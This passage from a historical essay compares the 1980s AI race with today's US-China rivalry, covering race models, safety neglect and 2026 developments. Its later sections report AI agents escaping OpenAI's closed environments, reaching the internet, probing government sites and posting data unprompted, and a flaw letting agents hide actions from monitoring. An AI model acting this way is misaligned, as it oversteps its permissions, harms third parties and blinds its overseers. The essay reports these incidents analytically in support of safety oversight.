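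The method also assumed that the program had all the relevant information about its surroundings, that nothing else changed those surroundings and that every action had predictable effects. These conditions might roughly hold on one person's computer, but not on a road. The method covered only half of Asimov's law. Weld and Etzioni expected users to be extremely annoyed by a program that tried to prevent human mistakes, and such a program might spend all its time looking for dangers.

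They were worried about programs that people would soon use, and they accepted that nobody could yet build a mind like an Asimov robot's. But their question of how to stop a machine from doing harm while it obeys an order also applies to far more capable machines. The US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the work, so some public money went to the problem, though outside the big programmes.

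### Why others dismissed the danger

If Hubert Dreyfus was right that programs could not even match human experts, there was no need to worry about programs that surpassed everyone. The failures of the 1980s made this view persuasive. DARPA's vehicle, for example, could not tell a shadow from the edge of a road. But Dreyfus's main argument was about programs that follow rules, so it offered much less reassurance about machines that learn from examples.

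Joseph Weizenbaum raised a moral objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that people should not give computers work that calls for human understanding and respect, such as judging a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient, even if the computers could do it. Fredkin thought this amounted to asking time to stop.

The two concerns are easier to combine than that exchange suggests. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that a country with a superhuman machine would get the full benefit only if it gave the machine all its information and followed the machine's advice. Countries that did so would dominate those that refused. In this scenario, people lose control by handing over one decision after another, each time for reasons that seem sensible.

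Other researchers did not want to discuss the subject. Fredkin said his colleagues became annoyed when he raised it. Some agreed with him but thought talking about it would be a disservice to the world, while others told him to wait until intelligent machines were more obviously on the way. He thought that would be too late, because the machines might improve within hours.

### What the official plans contained

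There is no known discussion of losing control of a superhuman machine in the plans for the Fifth Generation project, Strategic Computing or the Alvey Programme. The evidence comes largely from extracts, histories and parliamentary debates, so a passing remark in a committee paper could have been missed. But serious concern would probably have led to a research topic or a budget line, and there is no sign of either.

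In its 1983 plan, DARPA came closest to worrying about machines more intelligent than people. It acknowledged that commanders were uneasy about what autonomous systems might do as a crisis turned into a war, and it expected missile defence to rely almost completely on automatic systems. The worry, which CPSR shared, was about delegating decisions to fast and fallible machines. The Japanese planners described their computer as an assistant. Alvey's work on proving software correct would not have helped much, for the reason Smith of CPSR had given.

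The omission is understandable if officials took "machine intelligence" to mean a few useful abilities, but harder to excuse if they meant machines that would think like a human, as DARPA had described. Good had argued in 1965 that anyone who could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The idea was also familiar to people closer to the programmes, since Fredkin, Minsky and Moravec had all worked at universities that depended on DARPA.

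## Did the competition reduce the attention paid to safety?

The official plans did not discuss losing control of a machine, but planners may have left the subject out because it seemed remote, rather than because of competition. To show that competition was responsible, one would have to explain why rivals would take less care than a single developer, and find evidence that people in the 1980s behaved that way. Vinge offered an explanation in 1993, when he argued that safeguards would make a machine less capable. In 2013, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute put a similar idea in mathematical form.

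### A race in which caution costs time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the highest possible capability. If it is large, skill decides the race. If it is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled rival by skipping precautions.
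- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (nobody cares who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its machine works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

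Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and each knows the other's capability, which is 0.9 for Team A and 0.6 for Team B. If A takes every precaution, its score is −0.1. B can then win by cutting its safety to 0.69, which gives it a score of −0.09. A has to cut its own safety slightly to regain the lead, and the two teams keep cutting until A's safety reaches 0.3. A's score is now 0.6, which B could match only by taking no precautions, and a machine that is certain to cause a disaster is worth nothing to B. So A, the more capable team, wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

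At an enmity of 0.5, B gets some benefit from A's success, so A only has to cut its safety to 0.6. In general, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The danger is therefore greatest when the rivals are close in capability. If B's capability were 0.8, the gap would be only 0.1, and at full enmity the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent.

The result changes if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each team then chooses a safety of µ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and µ and *e* both equal to 1, this is 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing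 its choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

There is also a case in between, where each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It then chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
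| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger µ. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

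Surprisingly, the race is at least as safe when no team has any information as when the teams have some. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless hesitate to recommend secrecy, because it could damage the trust that rivals need to reach agreements. They prefer to encourage teams to merge, to build trust between them, and to favour kinds of research in which a team gains little by skipping precautions. Their hesitation has some historical support. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Zaidi and Dafoe studied the early years of nuclear weapons and found that secrecy can harm trust and an organisation's own deliberations.

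The weakest assumption is that every precaution slows a team down. With XCON, checking was part of building a good product. Hatz also describes another model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

### Short races and long ones

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues ask when rules would help. In their model, two competitors must complete a fixed number of steps. Each step brings a small benefit, and the last brings a large prize. An unsafe competitor skips precautions and works faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, and an inspector may catch it. Competitors can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, they imitate whichever strategy does best.

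In one example, the race has 100 steps and a prize of 10,000. That is 100 per step, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4, so winning is almost all that matters. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, so two unsafe competitors earn more than two safe ones unless the chance of a setback is above one third (1 − 1/1.5).

That is not enough to make competitors choose safety, however, because an unsafe competitor also takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose a competitor meets one rival of each type. If it is unsafe, it wins a whole prize against the safe rival and half a prize against the unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 prizes. If it is safe, it wins only half a prize. The unsafe competitor earns three times as much, 1.5 times as fast, which gives it an advantage of 4.5 to 1. Safe behaviour spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 78 per cent (1 − 1/4.5).

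The effect of regulation depends on where the risk lies:

- Below 33 per cent, the competitors do best by being unsafe, and they choose to be. Rules that force them to be careful leave them worse off.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but they drift into unsafe work. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without any rules.

If the same race has a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, and the ordinary benefits matter much more. Safe competitors and those that copy their rivals then usually do better than unsafe ones, provided that setbacks or inspections are likely enough. When the risk is low, competitors may even be too cautious, and encouraging them to take more risks would help them.

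These conclusions are based only on what happens to the competitors. A setback hurts the unsafe competitor and, in a variant of the model, the others in the race. If a setback could also kill people outside the race, regulation would be worthwhile in many more cases.

The 1980s looked more like a long race, because laboratories lived on annual grants, companies lived on sales, and nobody was near a final prize. Han and colleagues' model would therefore predict a fair amount of voluntary care wherever carelessness hurt the developer. DEC fits this prediction well, since it paid for XCON's mistakes. DARPA's vehicle contractor fits it less well, because it had more to fear from a missed demonstration than from a fault that appeared later.

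A little evidence of how people behave in such races comes from a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and technology companies. The companies generally ended up racing one another, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it a lower priority internally. These findings are suggestive, but they come from the recollections of the three people who ran the games, and the game was partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

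### Budgets and tests

Historical evidence that competition reduced attention to safety in the 1980s could include safety budgets shrinking as the rivalry grew, managers cutting tests to meet a deadline, or officials citing a rival to overrule a safety objection. It could also include projects under less pressure taking more care.

None of the main programmes is known to have had a separate safety budget, so there is no figure to track over time. The index of Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing has no entry for safety, reliability, testing or verification. This is weak evidence of neglect, because an index reflects what interested the historians, and ordinary engineering contracts may have included money for checking programs. DARPA commissioned the history but never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its files.

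There is more evidence about testing, mostly from DARPA's self-driving vehicle. Late in 1984, the agency added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Roland and Shiman suggest it may have wanted the demonstration to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. In December 1985, DARPA added a yearly preview of the next demonstration. An observer from BDM, a firm that helped DARPA run the project, worried that the pressure was encouraging the contractor, Martin Marietta, to take shortcuts. One example was a program that treated the road as perfectly flat. It ran quickly but failed on hills.

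But Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, including 60 runs over the whole track. The demonstrations also became stricter. In the first, the vehicle could drive without using its sensors for up to a quarter of the course, but in the second it had to use them all the way.

The deadlines mainly reduced the range of conditions that the vehicle could handle. That would have been dangerous on public roads, but in its first two demonstrations the vehicle moved at between walking and running pace on a test site near Denver. Competition with Japan also seems to have had little to do with the deadlines. DARPA wanted to impress Congress and the press, and ICOT was not building a vehicle.

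The schedule left university researchers little time to try risky ideas on the vehicle. In 1985 Carnegie Mellon offered to build two cheaper vehicles for less than $1.2 million. Some of DARPA's managers liked the plan partly because experiments could then fail without bad publicity. This was good for research, but it also meant Congress was more likely to see the successes than the failures.

### Appeals to a rival

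DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, admitted to using Japan to win support for Strategic Computing. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument. Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista recommended substantially more.

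Yet Cooper and Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, had returned from Japan convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a big enough advantage can take every precaution and still win. If DARPA's leaders believed their own assessment, they had no reason to neglect safety out of fear of Japan. But they had good reason to encourage that fear in Congress.

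No official is known to have answered a safety objection to Strategic Computing by saying that Japan would develop the technology first. Cooper does not seem to have mentioned a rival even when senators pressed him about missile defence in 1984.

CPSR, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett all published their doubts after Congress had approved the programme, when contractors and universities were already competing for the money. The appeal to Japan had worked before these main objections were in print, which may explain why nobody had to use it against them.

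The missile shield was part of a different rivalry, between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had started decades before Japan's announcement. The false alarms that worried CPSR had also started decades before it. Any loss of caution over nuclear weapons is therefore poor evidence about the effects of the competition to build machine intelligence.

### AI work under less competition

No one seems to have systematically compared AI projects that faced strong and weak competition, but the projects described earlier allow a rough comparison. Safety also received little attention before 1981, and Edward Fredkin's colleagues were already irritated in the 1970s when he raised the subject of superhuman machines. By 1979, people had tested individual programs, including MYCIN and XCON. DARPA's contractors tested their speech programs and the vehicle at least as often in the following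 decade, so testing did not obviously decline.

ICOT is a useful comparison because it had no products to launch and shared its work with foreigners. If commercial pressure was what discouraged safety research, ICOT might have done some, but none is known. ICOT even built a program that worked out possible judgments in criminal cases, a use of computers that Joseph Weizenbaum would have condemned however well the program worked.

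Two of the clearest early proposals about controlling machines, Peter Turney's 1991 review and Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 paper, appeared after the rivalry had faded. That timing is consistent with competition having reduced such work, but two publications are weak evidence. Weld and Etzioni also had another reason to write when they did, because people would soon be using programs that acted for them on their own computers.

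A simpler explanation for the neglect is that the machines were too weak to cause the harm that Good and Vinge feared. A planner who spent little on controlling superhuman machines in 1985 was not necessarily careless, because nobody was close to building one. This explanation does not apply to programs used for military advice or in automatic weapons, which were dangerous because their abilities were limited.

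### Research on correct software

Some of the money that governments spent because of the rivalry went to research that could make computers safer. Software engineering, one of the Alvey Programme's main subjects, included work on proving that programs met their specifications. ESPRIT paid for similar work, including the ProCoS ("Provably Correct Systems") project, which ran in various forms from 1989 to 1997. Its main partners were the universities of Oxford, Kiel and Oldenburg and the Technical University of Denmark.

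A proof about a program is of limited use if the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, introduces a mistake. ProCoS therefore tried to connect every stage mathematically, from the customer's requirements through the specification, the program and the compiler to the machine code, and in some work to the circuits. A fault at one stage would then show up as a step the researchers could not prove.

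The researchers also needed a way to reason about time. Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn developed the Duration Calculus, a logic for stating how long a condition lasts within a period. Suppose a gas burner must not leak for more than a twentieth of any period of a minute or longer. An engineer designs it so that every leak stops within one second and at least 30 seconds pass before the next. Any one minute can then contain at most two leaks, or two seconds of leaking, and the requirement allows three. The calculus lets the engineer prove that the design also meets the requirement over every longer period. Testing could not prove this because there is no limit to the number of periods to try.

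This was real safety research, and the fear of Japan had helped to start the programmes that paid for it. But the research did little to make AI safer. It suited systems such as burners, for which engineers can write down exactly what should happen. Nobody could write such a specification for "recognise an enemy tank" or "give good advice". And as Brian Cantwell Smith of CPSR had argued, proving that a system met its specification could not show that the specification was right. ProCoS also came when the panic about Japan was already subsiding.

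### Did competition lower safety attention?

The answer depends on whether one means the total attention paid to safety or safety's share of attention. The total probably rose, if it includes public argument as well as money and testing. Strategic Computing and the missile shield provoked organised criticism that earlier AI research had not, and Alvey and ESPRIT paid for work on making software correct.

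Safety's share of the effort may still have fallen. American federal spending on AI research more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, and there is no sign that work on preventing harm grew as fast. But there are no figures for that work for either year, so the evidence that competition reduced attention to safety is weak. Even proof that safety's share fell would not settle the question, because without the rivalry there might have been less safety research as well as fewer AI systems to worry about.

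### Did it change which risks people noticed?

There is moderate evidence that the competition reduced the attention paid to safety, and the evidence is strongest for officials. They talked about the danger of falling behind, not about what a faulty machine might do. Battista told Cooper that the Japanese were "invading our microelectronics industry", and British ministers gave foreign competition as their reason for the Alvey Programme.

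The critics also tended to focus on the areas that received funding, so CPSR concentrated on nuclear war and automatic weapons. Civilian expert systems drew much less public argument. But CPSR's founders were discussing nuclear war before there was an American programme to oppose, so the Cold War probably shaped their concerns more than the competition with Japan did.

The computer industry was also doing more immediate harm. Finn and DuPont describe chip factories in Silicon Valley where many workers were immigrant women exposed to toxic chemicals. Unions tried to organise the workers in the 1970s and early 1980s but failed, partly because of harassment. Local residents, supported by labour and environmental groups, protested against companies that had dumped chemicals and polluted the water supply. The government wanted to protect this industry from Japan, yet its safety problems received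 little attention in the debate about machine intelligence. There is no evidence that the rivalry caused this neglect, and some of the problems predated it, but a narrow idea of the danger made them easier to overlook.

### Did it make objections harder to act on?

This claim has the best support, but the evidence is only moderate. Fear of Japan helped Strategic Computing get funding quickly, and the funding gave many of the people best able to judge the programme a reason to support it. Roland and Shiman quote a participant at a 1985 conference who thought the programme was already a success because "we've got the money".

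Objecting could also be risky. Finn and DuPont report that members of the Technology and Society Committee, another activist group in Silicon Valley, risked losing their security clearances if they worked on defence contracts. A computer scientist who lost a clearance could also lose their job. The risk came from dependence on military money, which was older than the rivalry with Japan, but the new programmes increased the amount at stake.

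CPSR's success against the tracking feature in the FBI's criminal records database is a useful comparison. No foreign rival was building a better database of American criminals, so nobody could say the country would fall behind without the feature. The comparison is imperfect because a database feature is much easier to give up than a billion-dollar programme, and tracking innocent people raised obvious questions about civil rights.

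The debate over the missile shield, however, shows that rivalry did not make it impossible to act on objections. The Soviet Union was a far more frightening rival than Japan, but David Parnas and other sceptics still won a wide hearing, including from Congress's own advisers. Rivalry probably did make objections harder to act on in the case of Strategic Computing, because critics had to stop a programme that Congress had already approved.

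In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams reduce their own precautions to finish first. In Strategic Computing, by contrast, the rivalry helped to get a programme approved before outsiders had examined it, which could happen even if every engineer was as careful as before.

### Why the 1980s cannot test the prediction of disaster

Armstrong and colleagues predict how often the winner of a race will cause a disaster, but nobody won the race of the 1980s. Their model assumes that the team with the highest score builds the machine, however low that score is. In the 1980s no team was capable of building a powerful machine, so skipping precautions could not have produced one, and there was no risk of disaster for precautions to reduce.

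Suppose one theory gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster when a race ends, and another gives 5 per cent. A race that ended safely would favour the second theory by 95 to 33, or nearly three to one. If nobody finishes, both theories predict no disaster, and its absence favours neither. Nobody finished the race in the 1980s, so the lack of an AI disaster in that decade is no reason to think that racing is safe.

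The model's other prediction, that teams choose less safety when they have close and hostile rivals, can apply even if no team finishes. Historians could test it by comparing how much time and money similar projects spent checking their work, and by looking at whether this changed when a rival appeared to be catching up. Project records might show some of this. It would also be important to know what each team believed about its rivals at the time, because Cooper's private view of Japan was so different from the one he gave Congress.

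## How far does the comparison with the present rivalry hold?

Writers on the rivalry between the United States and China have used the 1980s as a warning and as a basis for forecasts. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) calls the decade or so after Japan's 1981 announcement the first AI arms race and draws policy lessons from it. *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (Frey, 2020) notes that many people once expected Japan to overtake the United States in technology, and argues that China is even less likely to do so.

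"Arms race" describes the earlier contest poorly. By Garvey's own account, the Japanese project was free of military influence, so of the two countries only the United States was thinking about weapons. Japan was also an ally that relied on American protection. China has nuclear weapons, so misjudging it could do far more harm than wasting a research budget.

Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues that governments can help a country catch up because planners can see what they need to copy, but that discoveries at the frontier come from many people trying different things, which a controlling state tends to discourage. The Fifth Generation project fits this argument quite well, since MITI committed itself to specialized machines years before anyone knew whether they would be useful. But American researchers, who had no national plan to follow, also failed to reach human-level performance, so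 the project's failure is weak evidence against planning. Frey returned to the comparison with Japan in *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025). In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he asked whether a few big American technology companies could hold back progress as he expects the Chinese state to.

### The argument over staying ahead

Some people want the United States to race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to make its systems safe. If American laboratories were a year ahead of China's, they could pause for six months to work on safety and still finish first, which they could not do with a one-month lead. Aschenbrenner also thought that a strong lead would let Washington negotiate international safety rules on its own terms.

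In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt the assumptions behind this: that China would do nothing while its rival gained an overwhelming advantage, that American leaders would care enough about safety to give up some of their lead, and that those leaders would resist using the technology to make themselves dictators at home.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose it, it might start a war, and the winner might lose control of the machine. They think uncertainty could lead to war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and both sides might expect to win. A country that saw its rival's systems improving very quickly might also attack before it was too late. But they concede that leaders may dismiss superhuman AI as science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear-armed country is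 dangerous. The risk of losing control seems better supported, since one careless developer would be enough to cause it.

In the panic about Japan, only the danger of losing the race got much attention. Nobody expected the competition to lead Japan to attack the United States.

Another weakness in Aschenbrenner's argument is that the American lead over China belongs to several firms that are also competing with one another. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and the other among a handful of companies. If OpenAI were a year ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only a few weeks ahead of Anthropic, its American rival, it could stop for six months and stay ahead of China, but it would fall behind Anthropic. The firms would therefore have to agree to stop together, or a government would have to make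 them.

### Machines and money

The programs have changed most. DARPA's vehicle mistook shadows for the edge of the road. In 2026 OpenAI assigned teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to break out of its closed research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Critics in the 1980s worried that programs would fail at their jobs, but programs this capable are dangerous because they may manage to do something nobody wanted.

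Spending has also grown, much more among companies than in government. The modern figures below come from *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the magazine Transformer based on research into how companies have used the Chinese threat. None of the sums is adjusted for inflation.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Japan's whole Fifth Generation project | about $327 million |
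| All US federal AI research in 1988 | $274 million |
| Pentagon's budget request for AI, 2021 | about $800 million |
| Pentagon's budget request for AI, 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| Funds raised by Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer | about $2 billion |
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | $13 billion |

American prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s. After adjusting for this, Microsoft has invested about 13 times as much in one company as Japan spent on its entire project. The Pentagon's request for 2024 was only two or three times federal spending on AI research in 1988, and this is a loose comparison because the request covers more than research. American companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which had no equivalent in the 1980s.

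In the 1980s ministries and armed forces set the goals, and companies often worked as their contractors. Companies now lead, while governments buy from them, restrict their exports and sometimes try to regulate them. Company leadership makes projects easier both to stop and to start. A chief executive can halt one quickly, and a company with willing investors can begin one without a vote in Congress, whereas DARPA had to ask Congress for money in hearings that critics could at least attend.

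The United States and China may not be running the same race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests between the two countries, including those to adopt AI in the armed forces and to spread it through the economy. The programmes of the 1980s had no shared finish line either, but people still feared defeat.

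### What each side knows about the other

ICOT welcomed visitors in the 1980s, but British ministers still had no reliable figures for Japanese spending. Today outsiders can test any model that a company sells or publishes, but not newer ones still used only inside the company. Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of ability are imprecise and often misleading. Computing power is easier to estimate. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. The essay describes this lead as larger than the American lead in model quality.

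China's intentions are harder to judge. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, its main national plan, does not mention human-level or superhuman AI and focuses on using AI in industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not tried to pool the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state attempt at general AI would probably require.

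Rendall and colleagues likewise find little public sign that China is racing to superhuman AI. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race has been constructed almost entirely by people associated with the United States. He also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two sources are less independent than they look. His claim goes a little too far. China announced in 2017 its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build human-level systems. A secret programme would also not appear in public plans, as the Soviet work on biological weapons showed, though enormous data centres are harder to hide than a laboratory.

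China seems to be competing hard in AI, but there is little evidence that its government is racing to build a superhuman machine. American officials who treat the two as the same are repeating a mistake the press made in the 1980s, when it confused Japan's supercomputer project with the Fifth Generation.

### Who gains from the threat

Robert Cooper's use of Japan to win money from Congress has a close modern parallel. According to a New Yorker report repeated by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a huge project to build human-level AI, and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

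Defence suppliers have made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have been counting only some kinds of government spending, because private investment in AI is much higher in the United States. In 2022, Scale won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

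As with Feigenbaum, a person with something to gain can still be right. It is more revealing that people use the same threat to support opposite policies. Anthropic has asked for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The threat from China cannot be a good reason for both policies, and alone it does little to show which is right.

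Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also funded some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. To its credit, the article criticises that network along with everyone else.

### Using a rival against safety rules

No official is known to have answered a safety objection to Strategic Computing by pointing to a rival, but the argument is common today. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have made companies test powerful models before release, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and his adviser David Sacks said the order had hampered American companies "without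 asking whether China would do the same".

These cases are better evidence that rivalry works against safety than anything known from the 1980s. They do not prove that the argument changed the outcome, since companies have always had other reasons to dislike regulation.

The argument may also weaken caution on the other side. Trump's 2025 AI plan opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer complained that this had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safeguards.

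### OpenAI's pauses

Safety gets far more attention than it did in the 1980s, when no outside group could inspect DARPA's programs. In 2026, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models.

The first halt followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second became public on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed odd behaviour by agents during the summer. Agents searching the Securities and Exchange Commission's website had copied public information and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. At the Department of Education, they had found keys to government data, though they collected only what was already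 public. Transluce, a firm that tests AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Those incidents were probably not the main cause of the pause. OpenAI later said it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, so it had stopped around 20 September, before the disclosure. It said it had stopped because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

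OpenAI's pause in frontier AI training shows that a leading company can stop while its rivals carry on. But the pause was short, so OpenAI gave up little. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to fix weaknesses and cut its training systems off from the internet. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

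METR and Redwood had found other problems in a trial review earlier in the year, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes when they published their findings in October, so readers had only the company's word that the system had improved.

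The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for the industry to slow down, which is roughly what one would expect if each wanted to be more careful but feared being the only one. President Trump refused to put "brakes" on the technology, because "we're leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way". By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a big lead is what allows the leader to be cautious, so if Trump is right about the lead, it is a good reason to slow down.

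### Talks with China

The United States and China are at least talking about the danger, which Britain and Japan never did in the 1980s. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk regularly about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements, which match closely except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers.

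The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Rendall and colleagues mention a useful precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without permission. Governments may be less willing to share some methods for making AI obedient, because these also make it more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

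Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that they agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

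Even if both governments mean it, the agreement only partly addresses the problem that worried CPSR, because an officer with no time to check a computer's advice is in charge only in name. Neither account describes a way for either government to verify that the other is complying.

The limits of the talks were obvious on the same day. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) quotes Trump telling the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries had not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement in June, and despite the new channel, none had been reached by late November.

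### Which lessons carry over

Governments should check claims about a rival, preferably with people who have no stake in the answer. They need to ask separately what the rival can do, what it is spending and what it is trying to build, because alarm about one easily turns into alarm about all three. The 1980s show that a country can provoke a costly response without trying to race anybody. Rendall and colleagues also fear that American talk of a race will push China into a real one. The 1980s offer less support for that fear, since there is no sign that MITI changed its plans because of Strategic Computing.

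Critics also need early access. CPSR made its case against Strategic Computing too late, while David Parnas was harder to ignore because he had sat on the missile shield's advisory panel. METR and Redwood could find the gap in OpenAI's monitoring only because the company let them look. The obvious next step is to let such groups test the repairs before training restarts.

China's strength has to be judged on its own evidence rather than inferred from Japan's weakness. Cooper and Kahn's low opinion of the Japanese work concerned ICOT, not Asian competitors in general. The figures for China's computing power and for its models suggest somewhat different conclusions.

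There is also little reason to expect the technology to fall short again. The programs of the 1980s depended on handwritten knowledge and ran on computers that were far too slow, and neither is true now. The analogy can mislead here. In a 2020 article, Frey compared the enthusiasm for learning from large amounts of data to the earlier enthusiasm for handwritten rules, and suggested that diminishing returns might bring another AI winter. ChatGPT, built by the method he doubted, appeared less than three years later. Progress could still slow for some new reason. Even if it doesn't, investors could lose a great deal of money, as the buyers of Symbolics shares did while expert systems kept spreading.
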